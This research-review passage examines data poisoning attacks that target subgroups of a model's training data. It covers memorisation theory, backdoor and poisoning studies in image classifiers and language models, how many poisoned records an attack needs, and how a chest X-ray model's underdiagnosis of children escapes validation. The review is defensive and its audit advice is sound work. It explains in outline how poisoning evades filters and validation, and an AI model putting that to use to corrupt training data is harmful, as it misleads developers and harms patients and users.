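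Feldman calls a label memorised if the model predicts it much more reliably when its record is in the training data than when it is not. A memorised label can affect other members of its subgroup because the model tends to treat similar inputs alike. He shows this effect for some linear classifiers and expects it in neural networks. The same effect that lets a correct label improve predictions for the rest of a rare subgroup also lets a false label harm them. If a subgroup has no honest records, one false record could decide the model's answer for all its members.

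In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that were not. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of predicting its label by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size.

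That difference is modest, but the researchers also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly helped the model classify a particular test image. For each of 1,298 test images, only one training image had this effect. The most strongly memorised images were a mix of unusual and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts.

The size of the benefit in other settings is uncertain. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that the theoretical results may not extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of features.

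Memorisation scores alone cannot identify the poison. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that useful rare records and mislabelled ones both score highly. Telling them apart means checking whether a record helps the model classify any test record correctly, which requires correct test labels.

A defender can also limit how much any single record can change the model, as differential privacy does. In results that Feldman cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He also cites evidence that accuracy falls more for less well-represented subgroups, which a defender may most want to protect.

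### Planted and natural features

A related problem arises with backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs. A model trained on the resulting dataset became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The altered training images were fairly realistic and correctly labeled, so a detector had no general basis for rejecting them.

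Some triggers occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on the original ImageNet data classify the image as "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can separate planted features from natural ones without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, for instance, assume that poisoned and clean records have separable representations. Some defences with guarantees assume that a model can do well using only features shared by more records than an attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic, citing Feldman's work on rare examples.

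Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on records with a feature when k other records with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more such record changes the output. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. They then searched for groups of records that strongly reinforced one another's labels and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of the data.

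In eight backdoor tests, accuracy on images with the trigger was 83% to 85% after this removal, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, instead assumes that training on poisoned records does not improve accuracy on clean ones. It did slightly better in six tests but worse in the other two, reaching only 71% in one.

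The strongest-feature assumption is less suitable for subgroup poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photograph of the breed quickly improves the model's accuracy on it. Their detector might therefore remove a legitimate minority subgroup. In the theorem's tied subgroup, the records labelled A and those labelled B reinforce their own labels equally, so feature strength cannot show which set is false.

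### How real networks differ from the model

For a subgroup whose honest labels all agree, the theorem's learner suffers no damage at poisoning rates below 1 and fails completely at rates above 1. In the subgroup attacks on neural networks, false labels did serious damage even when correct ones outnumbered them two to one, but no subgroup fell to zero accuracy when the ratio was reversed. The theorem therefore underestimates the harm to these networks at low poisoning rates and overestimates it at high rates.

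One reason is that real networks share information across subgroups. If pneumonia looks similar at all ages, correctly labelled adult scans can help the model learn the right answer for children. A defender could also use the adult scans to question the children's labels.

But this assumes that the subgroup follows the general pattern, and some subgroups are real exceptions. A model that has learned that birds fly should still accept ten penguins labelled "does not fly". The training data alone may not show whether an exception is real or planted.

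Despite the theorem, a developer could still notice that something is wrong. In a subgroup where labels normally agree, ten As and eleven Bs would be a good reason to investigate, even though the counts don't show which labels are wrong. This warning disappears if someone changes all ten original labels to B. Reversing the majority takes only six changed labels, compared with eleven added records.

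### Using verified records to choose between answers

Jagielski and colleagues limit their result to automatic defences without human input. They suggest that carefully annotated validation data might make a defence possible, provided the developer knows which subgroups might be attacked.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study how far a small amount of verified data can help. In their setting, semi-verified learning, an unknown share of a large dataset is honest and the rest may be arbitrary. The learner also has a few verified records from the honest source. If half of the large dataset is fake, the fake half may differ from the honest half only in its average, so the learner cannot tell from that dataset alone which half is real.

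They produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to correct, and use the verified records to choose among them. Choosing among M candidates takes on the order of log M verified records. In the theorem's example, two possible labels for each of five subgroups give 2⁵ = 32 candidates. If the honest labels within each subgroup agree, five verified records, one from each subgroup, are enough to pick the right candidate.

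Verifying randomly chosen records is less efficient, because most of them fall outside the small subgroup on which the candidates differ. A developer who has the candidate models can instead find inputs on which they disagree and ask an expert to label those. SAGE also relies on a few verified examples, but uses them to score individual records.

For more complicated learning problems, the available guarantees may be too loose to protect a small subgroup. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answer chosen from them with verified data could also be inaccurate. It calls the best achievable accuracy in semi-verified learning an open question.

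### Subgroup sizes and the origin of records

The proof also depends on the learner not knowing how common each subgroup is. Suppose a hospital knows from its patient register that a subgroup makes up 1% of its patients. In a random sample of 1,000 records, it would expect about ten from that subgroup, with a standard deviation of about three. If an attacker adds 11 to the usual ten, the total of 21 is suspicious, because only about 0.15% of clean samples would have at least that many. But an attacker who adds five would probably go unnoticed, since about 8% of clean samples would have 15 or more.

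An unusual total does not always show which records are false. If ten records are labelled A and eleven are labelled B, either set could be honest. If ten are labelled A and twenty are labelled B, the evidence favours A, because a random sample is about 70 times as likely to contain ten honest records from this subgroup as it is to contain twenty. A large attack can therefore help a defender who knows the subgroup's size identify the honest labels.

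Size checks also produce false alarms when a developer applies them to many groups. With 100 subgroups of 1% each, a threshold of 21 records would flag at least one group in roughly 14% of clean samples. Size checks miss attacks that change labels in place, such as the X-ray attack, because the number of children's scans stays the same. To detect that attack, the hospital would need to know roughly how many of those children should have pneumonia.

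Edit histories are better evidence of labels changed in place, but records of where data came from can expose added examples, such as by showing that they all came from one contributor. If six clinics supplied the ten As and one clinic supplied all eleven Bs, the hospital would have a reason to check that clinic's labels first. The clinic might still be right, perhaps because it sees different patients, so someone would need to reread some of its scans before discarding them.

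## How model size and the choice of subgroup change the risk

Jagielski and colleagues proved their result for a learner that decides each subgroup's label separately. Real networks do this to varying degrees. *Fragile Giants* tests whether networks with more parameters do it more, and are therefore more vulnerable to subgroup poisoning. In its experiments, larger networks were usually more vulnerable, although some subgroups were hardly affected in any model.

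### Why more parameters could mean more damage

The attacker in *Fragile Giants* changes labels that are already in the training data instead of adding records. In a subgroup of m records, the attacker flips

αm / (1 + α)

labels, so α is the ratio of false labels to the honest ones that remain. With 300 records and α = 2, that leaves 200 false labels and 100 honest ones. An attacker who added records at the same rate would need 600 of them, and all 300 honest ones would stay in place.

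The theory uses a number, δ, to describe how uniformly a learner treats a subgroup. Take a training record x and a randomly chosen member x′ of the same subgroup. With two classes, A and B, the learner must satisfy

|P(f(x) = A) − P(f(x′) = A)| ≤ δ,

where f is the trained model and the probabilities allow for randomness in training. If δ = 0, the learner is equally likely to answer A for every member. A learner that always answers A also has δ = 0, so the theorem keeps the earlier proof's condition that the learner makes as few training errors as possible. Flipping more than half of a subgroup's labels then changes its answer.

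The theorem gives the number of flips as 2γn, where γ is the subgroup's share of the population and n is the number of training records. This can't be the number of changed labels. In the earlier example, the subgroup has about ten of the 1,000 records, so the formula gives about 20 flips when there are only about ten labels to change.

Neither δ nor the theorem involves the number of parameters. The researchers cite earlier evidence that larger networks memorise more of the unusual records, and they expect a subgroup's own labels to count for more as a result. They do not measure δ in any network. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) supports the first step. On arithmetic problems with some deliberately wrong answers, networks with more capacity memorised faster. Early in training they also learned the wrong answers before the right ones, at least when every training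 step used the whole dataset. Filters that treat a high loss as a sign of a false label could miss wrong answers learned this early.

In an experiment with synthetic data, researchers scattered 25 subgroups of points over a plane and poisoned one of them at α = 2. The logistic regression boundary barely moved, because correctly labelled points from nearby subgroups held it in place. A two-layer network with 300 nodes bent its boundary to fit the false labels.

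### Tests on incomes, comments and faces

The main experiments consisted of 1,626 attacks on three datasets. On CivilComments, the model classified internet comments as toxic or nontoxic. On CelebA, it predicted gender from celebrity faces. The last two columns give the increase in average target damage from the smallest model to the largest, as a percentage of the smallest model's damage.

| Data | Training records | Subgroups | Smallest and largest model | Increase at α = 1 | Increase at α = 2 |
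|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 32,561 | 63 | Logistic regression, multi-layer network | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | 269,037 | 32 | BERT Tiny, DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 9 | ResNet18 (11 million parameters), ResNet101 (45 million) | 0% | 22% |

A 45% increase means, for example, 29 points of damage instead of 20. The effect agrees with the 2021 comparison of small and large models, but it did not hold for every subgroup. At α = 2, the larger model, DistilBERT, was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 comment subgroups.

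The possible damage to a subgroup of a given size also differed between datasets. In the largest model, damage to a subgroup that made up 3% of the training data reached about 80 points on the income data, 35 on comments and 25 on faces. (The same work also reports 79 points for a subgroup with 2% of the comments, which is hard to reconcile with the 35.) The researchers suggest that a model can single out a subgroup more easily when its defining features are explicit in the data. The income table has columns for sex and education, and comments about a religion usually name it, but an image model has to infer age from pixels.

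The form of the attack may also matter. In a subgroup of faces, the attack can swap the labels "man" and "woman", so the model would have to reverse its usual rule for those faces alone. Each subgroup of comments is either all toxic or all nontoxic, so the model has only one wrong label to learn.

### Model size in language models

More recent tests of model size mostly use language models, which are far larger than any model in *Fragile Giants*. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, training the finished models further on a smaller dataset. *Fragile Giants* describes this work as limited to backdoors, but two of its three tests had no trigger. In the test closest to subgroup poisoning, 0.5% to 2% of the 5,000 training examples answered questions about Joe Biden with a strong negative slant.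 Larger models generally picked up more of the slant, except in Google's Gemma-2 series, where they picked up less. Bowen and colleagues could not say whether large Gemma-2 models are unusually robust or small ones unusually vulnerable.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success in 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added ten poisoned examples of one task, such as writing a poem from a title, to 1,000 clean examples of other tasks. The attack succeeded if the model put the attacker's chosen name, place, animal or year into its poems. Average success in the Qwen-2 series was 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. In Qwen-3 it rose from 34% at 4 billion to 47% at 8 billion, while in Gemma-2 it fell from 38% to 36%.

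These figures look more like a loose upward trend, with the same exception, than no trend. The researchers' claim that the design of the poison matters more than model size is better supported. Their fine-tuning data also contained no honest examples of the attacked task, so even a small model had nothing to offset the ten false ones.

The third test concerns pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that included a tiny fraction of comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tuned the models on clean instruction-following examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned models preferred the promoted company than clean models of the same size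 did.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, model size made a difference only when poison was scarce. Even that difference may be due to the amount of poison, because Graf and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more text. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the smallest model was trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens (words or parts of words) and the largest on about 520,000. After tuning, the largest models kept less of the bias at the higher poisoning rate, so a developer who tests only the finished model could see the opposite of the trend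 in *Fragile Giants*.

Two other results suggest that larger models are more sensitive to poisoning, though neither involves a subgroup. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), which tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, larger models learned planted secret responses more readily. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that random corruption did more overall damage to larger models at a matched point in training, but that the damage also depended on how far training had progressed.

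The later work gives no reason to expect that size alone protects a model. It also does not confirm the percentages in *Fragile Giants*, because none of these language-model experiments flipped the labels of an annotated subgroup in a classifier.

### Small subgroups that did not take up the poison

*Fragile Giants* tested whether models learned the false labels in poisoned subgroups. In the smallest subgroups, they mostly did not. Average target damage was about 4 points for comments and 9 for faces, even at the higher poisoning rates. In the summary, this result appears as the claim that attacks on smaller, human-interpretable subgroups "often go undetected by these models". A reader could easily take this to mean that the models were damaged and nobody noticed, but the researchers did not run a detector or test whether a developer would notice the damage.

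If the poison did hidden damage in small subgroups, defenders have reason to search those subgroups more closely. If the models ignored the poison, small subgroups are safer than their size suggests, and a filter that removed their suspicious records might do more harm than the attack.

Model size mattered most for medium-sized subgroups. One of these contained 314 nontoxic comments that mentioned Buddhism. At α = 2, about 209 of them would carry false labels, yet BERT Tiny lost only 2 points of accuracy on the subgroup while BERT Medium lost 82. For the largest comment subgroups, average accuracy loss at this rate differed by only 2 points between the models.

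The evidence does not show that small subgroups are safe in general. *Fragile Giants* describes clustering as a way to choose subgroups, but its tests on real data used only annotated subgroups. The 2021 attacks did serious damage to small clusters of faces.

The five smallest comment subgroups also consisted entirely of toxic comments, so the effect of size is mixed up with the effect of class. If a clean model already misses many toxic comments of a certain kind, an attack cannot lower accuracy on them much further. Some of the face results are imprecise because a subgroup needed only ten test images to qualify. With ten images, a single mistake changes the error rate by 10 percentage points, more than the average damage in the smallest face subgroups.

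Comparing subgroups at the same α also favours the small ones. At α = 2, the attacker flips about 27 labels in a subgroup of 40 and about 3,700 in a subgroup of 5,541. The larger subgroup may suffer more simply because the attacker flips far more labels in it.

### How many false records a subgroup needs

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, by Rose, Suya and Evans, fixes the damage instead and asks how much poison it takes. The researchers trained linear support vector machines and looked for the smallest set of added records that made the model wrong about at least half of a subgroup. They define the difficulty of an attack as

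difficulty = number of poisoned records / number of clean training records.

Difficulty is expressed as a fraction of the whole training set, so 0.02 in a set of 10,000 records means 200 poisoned records. The attacks were stronger than label flipping because the attacker could choose features as well as labels.

The researchers first generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets, each with two classes that overlapped to different degrees, and attacked 12,317 clusters in them. Where the classes overlapped heavily, almost every cluster was easy to poison. In one such dataset, poisoning the hardest of the four illustrated clusters took 70 poisoned records for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, the illustrated clusters took from just over 5% to almost 36%.

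When the classes overlap, attacks need little poison because many records lie close to the decision boundary, and a slight shift in the boundary changes how the model classifies them. The clean model also already misclassifies some of a cluster's members, so the attacker has fewer left to change. When the classes are well separated, the position of the cluster matters much more. Of two clusters that were similar in size, about equally far from the boundary and classified perfectly by the clean model, one needed twice as much poison as the other.

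### The loss difference

The best predictor was how much worse a model would fit the clean data if it failed on the subgroup. To estimate this, the researchers generated several models that were wrong about at least half of the subgroup, took the lowest of their losses on the clean training data, and subtracted the clean model's loss.

Suppose the clean model has a total loss of 200 on 1,000 records. Two subgroups, E and M, have 20 records each. E lies at the edge of its class, and M lies in the middle. A model that fails on half of either subgroup adds 20 to the loss on that subgroup. For E, the boundary can move without affecting other records, so the lowest total loss for a model that fails this way is 220. For M, a straight boundary that separates the subgroup from its class also cuts through neighbouring records, which adds another 100 and brings the total to 320.

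Now suppose each poisoned record has a loss of 2 under the clean model and 0 under the failing model. Training prefers the failing model only if the number of poisoned records, N, satisfies

N > (loss of failing model − loss of clean model) / 2.

| Subgroup | Clean model's loss | Failing model's loss | Difference | Poisoned records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, at the edge | 200 | 220 | 20 | More than 10 |
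| M, in the middle | 200 | 320 | 120 | More than 60 |

These numbers are minimums, because training might produce a third model that still gets the subgroup right. The example also suggests why model size matters. A network that can curve its boundary around M avoids the extra 100 from the neighbours, so M takes no more poison than E. This would fit the experiment with 25 subgroups in *Fragile Giants*, although Rose, Suya and Evans tested only linear models.

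A real attack can need far more poisoned records than the minimum. When the researchers steered the same cluster towards two failing models, the one with the lower loss on clean data needed 87 and the other needed 647. A developer who tries one attack on a subgroup and finds that it needs many poisoned records therefore can't conclude that the subgroup is safe.

### Whether a description predicts vulnerability

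Rose, Suya and Evans repeated the test on the UCI Adult income data, using 15,682 training records. They formed 4,338 subgroups of low earners from combinations of up to three features, such as occupation, sex and relationship status. The loss difference again closely tracked how hard a subgroup was to attack, unlike the subgroup's size or the clean model's accuracy or loss on it.

A subgroup's describable features helped only a little in predicting how hard it was to attack. Among selected subgroups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, attacks tended to be easier if many people who fitted the same description were high earners, which makes sense because those people's correct labels already pull the model towards the answer the attacker wants. But difficulty still varied widely between subgroups with nearly the same share of high earners. Female clerical workers recorded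 as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 0.02 (roughly 310 poisoned records), compared with 0.07 (roughly 1,100) for those recorded as "not in family". A developer would have no reason to expect this difference from the two descriptions.

Individual inputs also vary in how vulnerable they are. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, each time trying to make the model assign one image to a particular wrong class. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. An average can therefore hide which subgroups or images are highly vulnerable and which need little protection.

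### What an easy target leaves for a filter

Attacks on the subgroups that are easiest to poison also leave the least evidence in the data, so a filter with a fixed quota discards more honest records. With a 5% quota, the filter would remove about 800 income records after an attack on the easier group of clerical workers, and at least 490 of those records would be honest. After an attack on the harder group, it would remove about 840 records, all of which could be poisoned.

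Poisoned records are harder to find in a larger dataset if their number stays the same. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the smallest model was trained on about 12 million documents and the largest on about 260 million. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000 would raise about 1,200 false alarms for the smallest model and 26,000 for the largest, while catching at most 250 poisoned documents for each. Nobody has shown that subgroup poisoning without a trigger also needs only a near-constant number of records, but if it did, the same arithmetic would apply.

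Measuring errors in each subgroup avoids this difficulty, because the damage can be large even when the poison is scarce. But a subgroup can also have a high error rate without being poisoned. On the income data, the linear model trained on clean data was wrong about at least half of the members in 1,602 of the 4,338 subgroups, and a developer who treated every such failure as a suspected attack would have been misled each time.

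The loss difference could help decide which subgroups to check first, although Rose, Suya and Evans did not test it for this purpose. A developer would train a model that fails on each listed subgroup and measure how much this raises the loss on the rest of the data. If somebody has already poisoned a subgroup, the false labels make the failing model look better, which moves that subgroup up the list. In the example with subgroup E, ten poisoned records would reduce the difference from 20 to zero. Subgroups that are naturally easy to poison would also appear near the top, so the developer would still need verified labels to distinguish them from poisoned ones.

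## Hidden underdiagnosis in a chest X-ray model

Most developers rely on validation with held-out records before they pay anyone to verify labels. The chest X-ray attack described at the start shows several ways validation can miss a badly damaged subgroup. Kulkarni and colleagues call the damage "undetectable", but they ran no detector and found it themselves by measuring errors for each group.

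### One group poisoned at a time

The images came from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, a public collection of 26,684 frontal chest X-rays. The researchers set aside 5,520 for testing and split the rest into training and validation sets in five ways. They trained DenseNet121, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs, to recognise pneumonia.

In each experiment they picked one of the 17 groups and relabeled a share r of its pneumonia cases as "no finding". They used seven values of r: 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

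The main measure was the false negative rate:

false negative rate = pneumonia cases the model misses / all pneumonia cases.

A model that misses 20 of 80 children with pneumonia has a false negative rate of 25% for children. The model gives each patient a score and reports pneumonia only if the score reaches a threshold, so the false negative rate depends on where that threshold is set. AUROC, used earlier to rate label checks, doesn't depend on a threshold. Here it measures how often a patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a patient without it.

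Kulkarni and colleagues also defined a vulnerability measure, ν. They compared the group's false negative rate with the rate for all patients at each value of r and fitted the curve

f(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + νr)),

where a sets the starting height and ν the steepness. If ν is positive, the group falls further behind the overall result as r rises. If it is zero or negative, the attack has not singled the group out.

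The measure, ν, seems to show how consistently a group does worse than average rather than how much worse. When the attack targeted women and girls, ν was 3.91 for them and exactly −3.91 for men and boys. The two sexes make up different shares of the data, so their gaps from the average should differ in size. The equal magnitudes suggest that the calculation ignored the size of the gaps, perhaps by recording only whether each group did worse than average.

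### Which groups fell behind

The table shows ν for the attacked group in the original test set and in two external collections, CheXpert and MIMIC.

| Group attacked | Training images | Test images | ν, original test set | ν, CheXpert | ν, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 10,436 | 3,249 | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Female | 8,071 | 2,271 | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Aged 0–20 | 1,071 | 415 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
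| Aged 20–40 | 4,682 | 1,475 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Aged 40–60 | 8,149 | 2,331 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Aged 60–80 | 4,380 | 1,249 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Over 80 | 224 | 50 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Male, 0–20 | 638 | 278 | 3.16 | −0.06 | 1.02 |
| Female, 0–20 | 433 | 137 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Female, 20–40 | 2,085 | 615 | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The youngest patients were the most vulnerable age group, and the 40–60 group was the least vulnerable apart from the over-80s, whom the researchers left out. Both results held when they repeated the attacks with two other networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. However, the order of the sexes reversed with those networks, and ν was higher for males.

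Kulkarni and colleagues write that the attacks harmed every group they targeted. By their own definition, though, girls and young women were unaffected, with a ν of −0.18. Attacking this group affected boys and young men more (ν = 1.99). An attack on boys and young men also affected girls and young women (ν = 2.45), and similar spillovers occurred between neighbouring age groups. An investigator who finds many missed cases among boys should have someone reread the girls' scans as well, because the false labels may be there.

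Whether small groups are more vulnerable depends on the measure used. The measure the researchers adopted showed no clear relationship with group size (rank correlation 0.34, p = 0.18), but two other versions they tried fell steeply as groups got larger (−0.87 and −0.89).

### Why the overall score hardly moves

Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the test set, so a 50-point fall in accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of the set lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points. With 10,000 test cases and 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 points. In 95% of samples, chance moves the result by up to about 0.6 points in either direction, so a 0.5-point fall would be hard to distinguish from chance.

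Underdiagnosis is even harder to see, because the extra errors affect only the sick members of the group. Suppose a fifth of the X-ray test images in every age group show pneumonia. The test set then has about 83 sick patients aged 20 or under. If poisoning makes the model miss an additional 40% of them, that adds 33 errors among 5,520 images and lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.5 points, nearly as large as the drop.

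The overall false negative rate would be a better warning in this example. Among about 1,104 pneumonia cases, the same 33 errors raise the rate by 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. A developer might notice the increase, but it would not show which patients the model was missing.

### A ranking score that stays the same

A developer who measures each group separately can still miss underdiagnosis by choosing the wrong metric. Kulkarni and colleagues found that between r = 0 and r = 75%, the false negative rate among patients aged 20 or under rose significantly, but neither the group's AUROC nor the model's overall performance changed significantly.

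This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the poisoned labels lower the model's scores for all children, from 0.7 to 0.4 for the sick and from 0.2 to 0.1 for the healthy. Every sick child still ranks above every healthy one, so the AUROC for children stays perfect. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model goes from detecting every sick child to detecting none.

### False labels in the validation set

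Kulkarni and colleagues monitored training using the loss on the poisoned validation set. At r = 100%, each case of pneumonia that a model detected in the attacked group raised its validation loss.

A mammography experiment shows how much false validation labels can add to the damage. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue in about 192,000 images from three makes of scanner. To simulate honest mistakes rather than an attack, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as "not dense", for one make of scanner at a time. They set the threshold so that the network would classify 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" as dense, once using correct validation labels and once using labels corrupted in the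 same way.

The table shows the true positive rate, the share of dense images that the model recognises, for the scanner with the false labels.

| Scanner with false labels | Share of images | No false labels | False labels in training only | False labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

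For Hologic, nearly all the damage came from the threshold. The false labels mark about 23,000 dense images in the collection as non-dense. If a model classifies 90% of those as dense, along with the permitted 10% of truly non-dense images, its false positive rate appears to be about 25%. The developer then raises the threshold until the apparent rate is 10%, which makes the model start to miss dense tissue.

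The true positive rate for Fujifilm images fell by 17 points even though the validation labels were correct and only about 0.35% of all labels were false. The threshold came from the overall false positive rate, which the Fujifilm images barely affect because they make up 2.7% of the images. Across all three scanners, the true positive rate would have fallen by about 0.6 points.

Stanley and colleagues also put false labels on a random third of the images. No model could distinguish this third from the rest, and the false labels did it almost no harm when the validation labels were correct. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar pattern when 25% of the positive cases in one group were mislabelled as negative. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a network distinguished the groups with an AUROC below 0.9, and it fell more as the groups became easier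 to tell apart.

One possible response is to remove information about the group from the representation. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tested this on CT scans by flipping lung-cancer labels for one sex at a time. As the share of flipped labels rose, the gap in error rates between men and women approached its maximum of 1 with the original representations, while it never exceeded 0.046 with representations altered to hide the patient's sex. But a small gap can also mean the model does equally badly for everyone. When Stanley and colleagues used false validation labels with their random third, the true positive rate fell from about 91% to 83% in all three thirds, with practically no gap between them.

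### Test sets without children

A hospital that distrusts its own labels could test the model on images from elsewhere. Kulkarni and colleagues ran this test on 191,023 images from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC, and found that most of the damage appeared there too. An attack on patients aged 60–80 had nearly the same effect in all three test sets, although this group makes up 23% of the original set and about 40% of each of the other two.

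The damage to the youngest group disappeared because neither CheXpert nor MIMIC includes children. The group's ν fell from 3.85 to −0.87 on CheXpert and −0.08 on MIMIC. Both have some images in the 0–20 band (1,702 and 1,489), but these presumably show patients aged 18 to 20, whose chests look like those of other young adults. The researchers found that the band behaved like the 20–40 group.

A results table for such a test would list the 0–20 group with more than a thousand images and an unremarkable error rate. Only a reader who knew the actual ages would realise that the test provided no evidence about small children. Broad age bands have the same drawback. For instance, *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) reports results by sex, age and race, but its youngest age group is everyone under 40.

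### Groups too small to judge

The original test set has only 50 images of patients over 80, and Kulkarni and colleagues drew no conclusions about that group. If a fifth of those images show pneumonia, the false negative rate is calculated from ten cases. With a true rate of 20%, the usual 95% margin is about 25 points either way, so a measured rate of 40% would be compatible with no damage.

The same problem may explain the odd result for girls and young women. Their group has 137 test images, perhaps 27 of which show pneumonia, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

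*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* reports only counts, not rates, for groups with fewer than 30 patients. A minimum of 30 is sensible for accuracy over all patients, but it is too low for the false negative rate, which is calculated only from patients who have the disease. If six of 30 patients have it, one missed case changes the rate by 17 percentage points.

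### How undetectable the damage was

In their slides, Kulkarni and colleagues use "undetectability" to mean that the attack harms the targeted group while sparing the others, and that the harm carries over to other test sets. Neither property shows whether an outlier filter or a label check would find the false labels. They leave defences to future work, noting that existing ones mostly address random label errors and that SPECTRE had some success against a related attack that uses triggers.

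Their results support a narrower claim, that a developer who checks only overall scores or poisoned validation data can miss the damage. The damage was visible in each group's false negative rate on correctly labelled test images. They recommend this kind of subgroup analysis and reporting the demographics of each dataset.

A count of the labels would have exposed the strongest attacks before training. At r = 100%, none of the roughly 1,240 training and validation images of patients aged 20 or under has a pneumonia label. If a fifth of these patients really had pneumonia, a developer would expect about 249 such labels but find only about 62 at r = 75%. Smaller attacks are harder to distinguish from a real difference in how often a group falls ill. At r = 25%, the count would be about 187, and few hospitals know the expected number precisely enough to notice the shortfall.

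### What a routine audit needs

A useful audit starts with the patient's age and sex for every test image. Without them, nobody can compute an error rate for children or even notice that the test set includes no children.

The audit also needs labels from someone who has reread the scans, including those labelled "no finding", because flipping hides sick children there. A radiologist who checks only the scans labelled "pneumonia" will find nothing wrong. To measure a false negative rate of about 20% to within 8 points, the audit needs around 100 sick children. If a fifth of the children are sick, this means rereading about 500 children's scans, whatever their labels. A random sample would have to include more than 8,000 patients of all ages to contain that many children, so sampling each group separately requires much less rereading.

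Auditors should measure false negative rates at the threshold doctors will use, and compare each group's rate with more than the overall average. When half the pneumonia labels for patients aged 20 or under were false (r = 50%), the group's false negative rate was still 4 points below the overall rate, so an auditor who looked only for groups that did worse than average would have passed the model. At r = 75%, the group's rate was 5 points above the overall rate. Neither gap was statistically significant. If the hospital has an earlier, trusted model, comparing the group's rates under the two models could reveal the increase.

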